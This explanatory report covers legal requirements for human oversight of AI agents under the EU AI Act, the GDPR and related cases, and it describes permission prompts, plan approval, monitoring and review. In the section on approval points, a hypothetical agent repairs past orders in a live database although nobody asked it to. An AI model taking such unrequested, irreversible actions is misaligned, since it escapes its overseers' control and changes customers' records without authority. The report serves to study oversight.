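# Legal requirements for human oversight and the actual review of AI agents' work

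## Agents, approval points and the legal question

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives a working definition of human oversight: at least one person monitors what an automated system does, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Several laws require this kind of oversight, including the EU's AI Act, which requires it in Article 14 for systems classed as high-risk. Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that the models of oversight behind such rules come from systems with identifiable moments at which a person can step in. For example, a bank employee looks at a credit score produced by software before the bank acts on it. AI agents instead carry out long chains of actions, and the person who set the task may see nothing until the end.

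### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, commands, email or databases. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this process in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. For example, an agent given photographs of receipts from a business trip would transcribe each one, pick out the amount and vendor, choose an expense category and submit the claim through the company's system. If the system flagged a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask permission to check the expense policy and then try again.

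Conventional software typically follows a fixed route to its result. An agent may generate a different route each time, according to a report on agentic AI by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Nobody can therefore determine the exact steps in advance by reading the program. "AI agent" is not a legal term in the EU, but in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents, so that the rules for AI systems also apply to them.

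A person using a chatbot reads every reply, which also serves as a check. Suppose an online shop's checkout applies some discount codes twice. A developer can paste the faulty code into a chatbot, read the suggested correction, copy it into the shop's software and run it. The chatbot produces only text, so nothing in the shop changes until the developer acts on it.

She can also delegate the task. She writes one sentence asking an agent to fix the fault. The agent searches the code, edits four files, runs the tests, corrects one of its own mistakes and delivers the finished change forty minutes later. Each step builds on the one before, and she sees none of them unless she chooses to look.

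AI agents change the human overseer's job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast agents with older systems, where oversight meant checking whether a single prediction or risk score was correct. An agent generates many intermediate actions and outputs, faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task done and has to guard against harm at the same time.

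### Where a person can stand

The developer could take part in the discount-code task at six points, some of them before the agent has changed anything.

She can set limits beforehand. She might write a file of standing instructions that explains how the shop's code fits together, and block any command that touches the database of live orders. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of software developers, calls this "a priori control". In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a "deny" rule blocks the tool it names in every mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. A written instruction is weaker because it works only if the model follows it.

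In plan approval, a person accepts or rejects what an agent proposes to do before it starts. For the discount fault, the agent might propose to change the function that totals the basket, add a test for repeated codes and repair past orders that the fault had affected. The developer did not ask for repairs to past orders, so she can strike them from the plan. Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands but, in most set-ups, cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. When approving it, the user also chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent carry on under automatic checks.

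During a task, the agent may show a permission prompt, which is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. The agent would stop for approval before editing the basket function, before running the tests and before downloading a missing software package. Users can usually choose which actions need approval. Anthropic gives the example of someone who always lets an agent read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before the agent sends it.

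Approval prompts become a burden as tasks grow longer. Someone who has to approve dozens of actions may stop reading the prompts, and Baum and colleagues add that continuous review of every action would defeat the autonomy that people use agents for. One response has been to have a second AI model review actions during the task in place of the user. Claude Code does this in its "auto mode", which Anthropic has made the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

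Live monitoring means watching the agent as it works, through a log of its actions or its written reasoning, and interrupting it when something goes wrong. The agent does not pause for review, so if the developer notices that it has begun to rewrite the shop's tax calculation, she has to stop it herself. A quick action may be over before she has understood it.

End-of-task sign-off is a person's single approval of an agent's work after the agent has finished it. In software development, it usually takes the form of a merge. The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. A developer reads the "diff", which shows the lines added and removed, and if she is satisfied, she merges the change into the shared code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how some companies already run agents that deliver finished pull requests to engineers.

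Her sign-off decides whether the new code goes into the shop's software, but it does not control what the agent did while working on the task. If the agent repaired past orders directly in the live database, those customers' records changed before she opened the pull request, and refusing the merge will not change them back.

Later audit happens once the result is already in use. A senior colleague might read a month of the agent's logs, find that it often edits files unrelated to the task, and tighten its limits. Audit is also used outside software development. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a setting in which tutors review records of students' exchanges with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers.

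### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI use "human in the loop" for many kinds of involvement. Mitchell and colleagues include giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data, and they trace the phrase to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a stricter, causal definition. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's act, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

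What matters is the effect of doing nothing. Under a system that acts only when a manager approves, a manager who goes to lunch holds everything up. Under a system that acts after ten minutes unless the manager objects, the same lunch lets everything through. Applied to the discount-code task, the test gives these results:

| Point | If the developer does nothing | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | The agent works under its default settings | On the loop, in advance |
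| Plan approval | The agent does not start editing | In the loop for the start of the work |
| Permission prompt | The agent does not take that action | In the loop for that action |
| Live monitoring | The agent carries on | On the loop |
| End-of-task sign-off | The change stays out of the shared code | In the loop for the merge |
| Later audit | The result stands and the limits stay as they are | On the loop, for future tasks |

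Whether a human is in the loop depends on which process one examines. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Likewise, a developer who only merges the pull request is in the loop for the merge. She was at most on the loop for the commands that produced the change, and neither in nor on the loop if she was away from her desk. A company can therefore truthfully report that its agent works with a human in the loop even if the human controlled only the last step.

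Being in the loop does not make someone an overseer. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A process with a mandatory sign-off can't continue without it, however routine it becomes, but a person who clicks "approve" every time without exercising judgment is not overseeing the system. The same person may both sign off and oversee. Baum and Laux see a tension in this, because someone whose action is needed for the process to run may lack the critical distance that oversight requires.

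### Automation bias and nominal oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS concludes that when an operator accepts a result as valid primarily because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify people as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but, by the EDPS's account, frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Frequent agreement does not by itself prove bias, since the recommendations may have been right, but the worry is that officers would have agreed with wrong ones too.

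Oversight is nominal when the person responsible for it lacks the time, information, competence or authority to change the result. A developer with five minutes to review a diff of three thousand lines lacks time, a manager who sees only the agent's own summary lacks information, and a reviewer who has never worked on payment software lacks the competence to review changes to it. As an example of missing authority, the EDPS cites the algorithm that Ofqual, an exams regulator in the UK, used to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

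Automation bias and nominal oversight call for different remedies. Automation bias is a habit of mind that can affect even an expert with full authority and enough time. Nominal oversight results from how an organisation arranges the job, so a conscientious reviewer cannot fix it by paying closer attention. The two can occur together, as when a reviewer with too little time defaults to trusting the machine.

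### The question and three answers

If a person's only part in an agent's task is to approve the finished work, does that approval satisfy a law that requires human oversight?

One view is that a person's approval of an agent's finished work can meet a legal requirement for human oversight, provided that the reviewer is able to judge the work and free to refuse it before it takes effect. Critics regard such approval as oversight in name only, because a reviewer who sees the work only at the end is poorly placed to judge how the agent produced it or to change what it has already done. Baum and colleagues argue that oversight must also come earlier, in the rules and limits that a person sets before the agent acts.

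Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as what reviewers look at and how often they notice a mistake. Most of the published evidence concerns coding agents, while the strictest laws concern decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe existing research on the oversight of agents as largely conceptual. They interviewed software engineers because these are the professionals most likely to understand the technology's limitations.

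Software development is also an unusually favourable setting for checking a machine's work, because the reviewer has a diff and a set of tests and can often reverse a bad change. Zhu and Cai (2026) observe in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a narrow coding agent with those aids may be easier to verify than a more capable general model that operates an account through its on-screen interface.

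In recruitment, where the ICO expects early agents to filter applicants and hold first interviews, the approver has less evidence to check. A manager who approves a shortlist of ten from 400 applicants signs a document that leaves out the other 390, and she has no test to check whether the agent was right to reject them. Zhu and Cai treat people in these applicants' position as a separate group, who bear the consequences without having delegated anything and who need their own means of contesting the result.

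Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the problems that experienced developers meet to be worse for other users, so evidence from developers may understate the difficulty for others. That is reasonable, but their interviews cannot confirm it, and a recruiter with one short application to read may have an easier task than an engineer with thousands of lines of unfamiliar code.

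## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the EU's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it falls under one of the uses or products that the Act lists for its strictest duties, such as hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, the party that develops a system and places it on the market. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, and they now start to apply on 2 December 2027.

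Neither article mentions end-of-task sign-off, so whether it satisfies the Act depends on how regulators and courts interpret general terms, mainly "effectively", "enabled" and "as appropriate and proportionate".

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, treats this paragraph as the article's overarching objective in its guide for companies. The duty concerns the product, so a provider would breach it by selling a hiring agent that customers could not monitor or stop, even if no one was harmed.

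The article does not define "effectively". It also refers to "the period in which they are in use", which is easy to apply to a credit-scoring program that produces one score at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in a single task. For an agent, the phrase could mean the system's whole working life, which would include a review after each task, or a single run, which would be over before such a review began.

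Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used for its intended purpose and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most under this paragraph for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore can't offer a human reviewer as a substitute for an accurate system. A regulator can also use this aim to test any approval step by asking whether the person could have prevented the harm in question.

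Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Autonomy is the most directly relevant factor for agents, since they choose their own steps. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists two types of measure: those the provider builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those it identifies for the deployer to carry out. For example, a hiring agent might show a permission prompt before it sends any rejection email, or its instructions might require the employer to have a recruiter read every rejected application. Either type alone is enough under the Act, so a provider could in principle leave all of the oversight to deployers' procedures, as long as it worked out those procedures beforehand and they suited the risk.

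Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do five things:

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation well enough to notice and deal with anomalies |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, above all when the system informs or recommends human decisions |
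| (c) | Interpret the system's output correctly |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state |

AESIA groups points (a) and (c) under understanding and the other three under the overseer's autonomy. In its view, points (d) and (e) determine how much oversight there really is.

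Sign-off at the end of a task mainly exercises the power in point (d) to disregard the system's output, as when a manager rejects an agent's shortlist. Point (a) goes further because it refers to monitoring the system's operation, and a finished shortlist may reveal little about how the agent operated. Point (e) concerns interrupting a system while it is running, so an agent whose only control was an "approve" button at the end would be hard to reconcile with it.

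However, paragraph 4 is about what overseers are "enabled" to do. Suppose a hiring agent keeps a readable log and has a working stop button, but the manager looks only at the final shortlist. The provider could argue that it has met its duty by supplying the controls, and that the Act does not oblige her to use each of them on every task. But paragraph 1 requires that oversight be effective. If the agent finishes in ninety seconds and the log runs to sixty pages, she can use the controls only in theory, and the oversight is hardly effective.

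The five abilities also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might cite this wording to argue that frequent interruptions are disproportionate when the manager can still reject the whole result. Paragraph 3 limits this argument because it ties the oversight measures to the system's autonomy as well as its risk, which makes light oversight harder to justify for more autonomous agents.

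Point (b) is unusual because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. A provider can warn people about automation bias and design the interface to counter it, but cannot guarantee that a reviewer will stay alert after hundreds of cases.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. Matching faces on live CCTV against a police watchlist is one example. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

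Paragraph 5 is the only place where Article 14 expressly requires human confirmation before anyone acts on a result. One inference is that lawmakers could have required prior approval for every other high-risk use but chose to leave the method open, which supports the case for a single sign-off. But paragraph 5 requires two people to verify each match separately before it has any effect, which is much stricter than having one manager approve a list that an agent compiled from 400 applications.

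### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the official text of the deployer's duties. Deployers must take measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions for use (paragraph 1) and must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (paragraph 2).

These conditions rule out many of the causes of nominal oversight. A junior recruiter who may not overturn the agent's ranking lacks authority, and a head of department who has never learned how the agent ranks people lacks training. Paragraph 2 does not mention time or information. "Support" could reasonably cover both, since a reviewer with two minutes per case and no access to the applications has little support. However, no authoritative ruling confirms that reading.

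Article 26(3), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Articles 14 and 26 therefore set no minimum time per case, and they set a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification. Deployers must still carry out the measures. For example, if the instructions tell an employer to have a recruiter check each rejection before the agent sends it, the employer breaches its duty if it reads only the final shortlist.

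IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, describes companies that point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26(2). A chart can show who the overseer is and perhaps whom that person may overrule, but it cannot establish that the overseer understands the agent or has received any training.

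Article 99 sets fines for breaching the duties in Articles 14 and 26 at up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Member states lay down the detailed rules, which may also include warnings and non-monetary measures. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) changed the maximum to the lower of the two figures for small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

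### When an agent is high-risk

These requirements apply only if an agent is a high-risk system, which the Act defines in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I, if a third party must assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

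The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission interprets these categories. The list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive and covers only some systems within the eight areas. In employment, for example, software that ranks applicants is high-risk, while a tool that assigns desks in a shared office is not.

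Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An ordinary coding agent is usually outside the high-risk class because writing and testing software is not an Annex III use. Article 14 would not apply to the agent that repaired the online shop's discount codes, even if it ran with no human involvement. Most developers who review agents' pull requests are therefore not required to do so by the Act.

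A coding agent can still become high-risk through a change of use. Suppose a company gives its coding agent a folder of CVs and has it score the applicants. Under Article 25(1), as the European Commission explains it, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. The company would then be responsible for designing the oversight as well as staffing it. A product that rates programmers on the quality of their pull requests would probably be high-risk from the start, since Annex III includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers.

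#### Adding a person does not change the class

The European Commission says in its draft that a provider cannot avoid Article 14 by placing a person at the end of the process, because human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose or the area in which people will use it, and purpose determines the class. The duty of oversight follows from high-risk status, so if oversight also removed that status, a provider could escape the duty by partly performing it.

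The draft applies this reasoning to several systems with a human reviewer. One ranks job applicants into lists such as a "top 5". Recruiters can override it, but it is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Another produces risk scores from background checks, and employers may drop applicants with poor scores before a caseworker opens their files. A third sets drivers' pay on a ride-hailing platform, where human oversight exists formally but appeals rarely change the result.

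The European Commission interprets the word "decisions" in the rules on managing workers the same way. In its view, an AI system "makes" a decision even when a person formally takes it, if that person relies significantly on the system's output. In recruitment, it is enough for the system to influence the process appreciably.

These examples are about classification, so they do not establish that the recruiters or the ride-hailing platform would breach Article 14. A high-risk system can be lawful if its oversight is good enough. But the examples make it harder for a company to defend a sign-off merely by pointing out that someone signed, because the Commission already distinguishes a reviewer's formal role from her actual influence.

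#### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform a listed use but do not materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. It may:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned documents into text;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
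- perform a preparatory task before an assessment, such as looking up the relevant legal provisions.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for exemption from the high-risk rules. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can check that decision and order corrections. They can also penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules.

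Human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but according to the European Commission, a provider cannot qualify simply by requiring a person to take part. A system that recommends an outcome in an individual case does more than prepare the decision, even if an official makes the final choice.

According to the draft's discussion of the third condition, "proper human review" should be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer should consider the material behind the original human assessment together with the AI system's result. This description applies only to the exemption and does not define oversight under Article 14. However, it suggests what the Commission expects when a legal text requires real review, and reading an agent's own summary would not meet that expectation.

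#### Agents made of several parts

An agent often combines functions that would be harmless on their own. A recruitment agent might organise the information in CVs, verify professional memberships, rank the candidates and schedule the interviews. Ranking is high-risk, but the draft treats the other three functions as exempt when separate systems perform them.

The European Commission would assess the combined agent as one system. If its linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the provider can't avoid the rules by splitting the agent into modules that would each be exempt on their own. A function remains exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case. A scheduling tool that only receives the names of candidates a recruiter has already chosen would probably count as separate.

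The draft is not entirely consistent on this point. Paragraph 75 applies the rule to agents whose linked actions jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 can be read more broadly, as denying the exemption to any Annex III system that is part of an agentic system. The narrower reading fits the draft's general emphasis on purpose, but providers will need the final text to clarify which reading applies.

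When the agent is assessed as a whole, the high-risk requirements apply to the combined system, including the steps that lead up to the ranking. A provider that designed oversight only for the final shortlist would have to explain why that was enough when earlier steps shaped the list.

#### Agents sold for many purposes

Many agents have no single purpose, and the same product may write code and sort email. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat such a system as including high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes them.

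The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed, multi-purpose systems have high-risk intended purposes, and warns that it may be hard to rebut. It notes that many providers explicitly advertise general-purpose AI for work such as recruitment and public-sector decisions.

Whether a coding agent is classed as high-risk therefore depends partly on how its provider markets it. A provider that consistently presents its agent as a software development tool has a strong case that the agent is not high-risk. If it promotes the same agent for any office task and demonstrates it filtering job applications, a clause against recruitment use would probably not keep the agent out of the high-risk class.

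#### The status of the guidelines

The European Commission does not appear to have adopted its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems yet. According to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the public consultation runs until 23 July 2026 and formal adoption is to follow. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

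Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a starting point, so a company that classifies its agent differently would need to document its reasons. The guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. The European Commission intends to issue separate guidance on the requirements for those systems, which will be more directly relevant to what a reviewer must do.

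### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's amending law, explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the date would have raised compliance costs. The Commission's guidance was also late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the guidance had been due on 2 February, and that the delay was a key reason the amendment passed quickly. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

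The Official Journal carried the amendment on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records, and it entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. The dates now depend on the type of system:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for Annex III uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
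| New AI products and safety components under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in their design |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if they were already on the market |

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, and no court has applied it. Companies designing oversight for agents today are preparing for a rule whose main terms have no authoritative interpretation.

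The exception for existing systems could delay the effect of Article 14 for much longer. It covers a whole type and model once the provider has lawfully placed a single unit on the market. A provider could launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and still sell that model to new customers in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stayed the same. Agents change often, which may limit the exception's use. Replacing the underlying AI model with a newer one could well be a significant change, although the recital that explains the exception does not address it.

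The European Parliament and Council of the EU moved machinery out of the part of Annex I to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The oversight rules for an agent that acts as a safety component in an industrial machine would therefore be in that law.

The amendment also adds Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of AI that independent assessment bodies may be qualified to examine. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". This code defines an assessor's field of work and does not create a separate oversight duty for agents.

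### The draft standard and the Spanish guide

Article 14 leaves the technical detail to other documents. A harmonised standard would supply some of it, and a system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, deals with logging, transparency and human oversight.

AESIA's guide of 10 December 2025 listed prEN 18229-1 as under development, and in July 2026 lawmakers were still citing late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Until the standard is final and the EU formally recognises it, providers that follow the draft get no legal presumption of compliance, and its requirements for reviewers may change.

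AESIA's own guide is more concrete and uses two invented examples, a smart insulin pump and a system that calculates financial aid for families. The agency developed the guide through Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme in which companies and authorities worked together on compliance. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to revise it in light of the 2026 amendment.

The guide distinguishes a "human in the loop", who intervenes in every action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who can later reverse actions the system has taken automatically. These definitions depend on when the person can intervene, whereas Baum and Laux's depend on whether the process can produce its result without the person. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It describes later review as "not particularly recommended",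 because harm to someone's fundamental rights may be difficult to undo.

In the insulin example, the system proposes a dose, and a doctor must approve or adjust it using the patient's blood readings before the patient refills the pump. In the aid example, an official checks each proposed amount against the family's economic and social circumstances. Both reviewers need the evidence behind the proposal and the power to change it. AESIA also expects the system to explain its results in language suited to each user, and to show rejected families what would have made their applications succeed.

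AESIA's most specific measure against automation bias is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong results in a test environment. For example, it might propose an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it to train staff and to evaluate whether they can oversee the system.

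Such a test could show that a reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot a serious error, which a signed approval would not. It is less informative about everyday habits, since a doctor who knows she is being tested may check more carefully than she would at the end of a long shift. AESIA limits forced errors to test environments because a deliberate mistake in real use could cause harm.

Training should likewise end in an evaluation. The guide also calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately, whichever form of oversight the deployer chooses, and for records of the system's proposal and the person's final action.

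How this advice applies to agents depends on what counts as an "action". AESIA acknowledges that a person often cannot intervene in every action because a system may perform so many. In its two examples, however, the person reviews one proposal per case, either a dose or a sum of money. An agent may search databases, contact third parties and discard information before it proposes anything.

If each of those steps counts as an action, permission prompts throughout the task would fit the guide best. If only a result that affects a person counts as an action, one approval at the end of each case could be enough, provided that it comes before the result takes effect and before the agent does anything irreversible. Approving a whole batch would not be enough on either reading, because the official in AESIA's aid example must validate each family's amount against that family's circumstances.

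## What other laws count as real human involvement

Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, most of the other laws that require a person to take part in automated decisions already apply. They mainly protect people from decisions such as refusing a loan or closing a driver's account. A developer who merges an agent's fix to an online shop's discount codes isn't making a decision about an individual, so these laws rarely affect ordinary coding work. They matter when an agent shortlists job applicants, freezes bank accounts or assesses insurance claims.

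The laws give human involvement different legal effects. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the data protection rules of the UK and California, a company avoids the restrictions on automated decisions if a person really takes part in the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive and California's SB 1120, a law on health insurance, reserve certain decisions for people. Article 50(4) of the AI Act exempts publishers from labelling AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

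### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. An employer that rejects applicants through a hiring agent is normally the controller, even if it bought the agent from another company. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, explains that the EU Court of Justice reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle. The employer must therefore comply even if no applicant objects.

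The prohibition has three exceptions, and the lawyer Thomas Helbing describes them as exhaustive in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

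The legal effect of human involvement therefore depends on when it happens. If a recruiter takes a real part in the decision before a rejection goes out, the decision is not "solely" automated and the prohibition does not apply. But if a recruiter looks at the case only after the applicant complains, the original rejection was still solely automated, and the employer needs one of the exceptions to justify it.

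The GDPR does not define how much human involvement is enough. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines known as WP251, first issued in 2017 and later endorsed by their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the guidelines' main test, involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats this test.

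WP251 treats a decision as not solely automated if, for example, a person reviews what is in effect a recommendation from an automated process and takes other factors into account before deciding. But if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Helbing likewise considers a purely formal confirmation insufficient.

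This test does not rule out a review at the end of an agent's task. A recruiter could receive a finished ranking, read the applications and choose different candidates. But she needs access to the "other factors", which the agent's report may leave out.

The guidelines set a similar standard for reviews that people request after a decision. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* summarises it as a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. A reviewer who merely confirms that the agent followed its usual procedure would not meet this standard.

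### When a score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered whether a decision can happen before the person who formally makes it becomes involved. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a negative assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only prepared information and that its customers made the decisions.

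The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA could then avoid Article 22 even though it alone knew how it had calculated the score.

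The same reasoning could apply to a company that runs a hiring agent for other employers. Suppose the agent scores applicants and employers reject nearly everyone below a certain score. The score may then be the decision, and the company that produced it cannot rely on the employer's manager signing each rejection.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it did not need to establish whether the bank's staff were careless. This makes the test different from a test for automation bias. A lender might follow low scores because they predict missed payments well, and the scores would still largely determine who gets a loan.

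The judgment is harder to apply when one company both runs the agent and employs the reviewer, because that company is responsible for the whole process and the gap that worried the court does not arise. The reviewer can still keep a decision outside Article 22 by exercising real influence over it, but that influence would be harder to demonstrate if the reviewer had agreed with the agent almost every time.

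### The Uber and Ola cases

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt more directly with human approval on 4 April 2023, when it ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that employees in a specialist team examined the cases and made the decisions.

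The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained their qualifications or knowledge, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before the deactivation. In related rulings that day, the court also treated other automated processes at the two companies, including calculating fraud-probability scores, as decisions under Article 22.

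Of these cases, this one is the closest to an end-of-task sign-off, because Uber did have people in the process. Uber lost because its evidence did not show enough about what they contributed. A company in the same position would need to show who reviewed a case and what that person knew and considered.

Uber's later fine concerned decisions with no human involvement. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced that it had fined the company €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently, and the driver lost the income from it.

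CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from France's data protection authority, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore provides little guidance on how thorough a review must be. It is clearer on timing, since the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, says in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. The EDPB says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

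In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Hennis (2026) concludes from the fine that a company that buys its software can make the supplier contractually responsible for logs and accuracy tests, but as the controller it must still provide the human involvement. He proposes that a reviewer should know why the system flagged a particular person, have enough time and training, and disagree with the system often enough to prove that disagreement is possible.

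Hennis's last condition goes beyond the guidelines and can mislead, since a reviewer may always agree with the system simply because it is accurate. The employer would then need other evidence that she could have refused, such as her notes on the material she examined.

### The proposed change to Article 22

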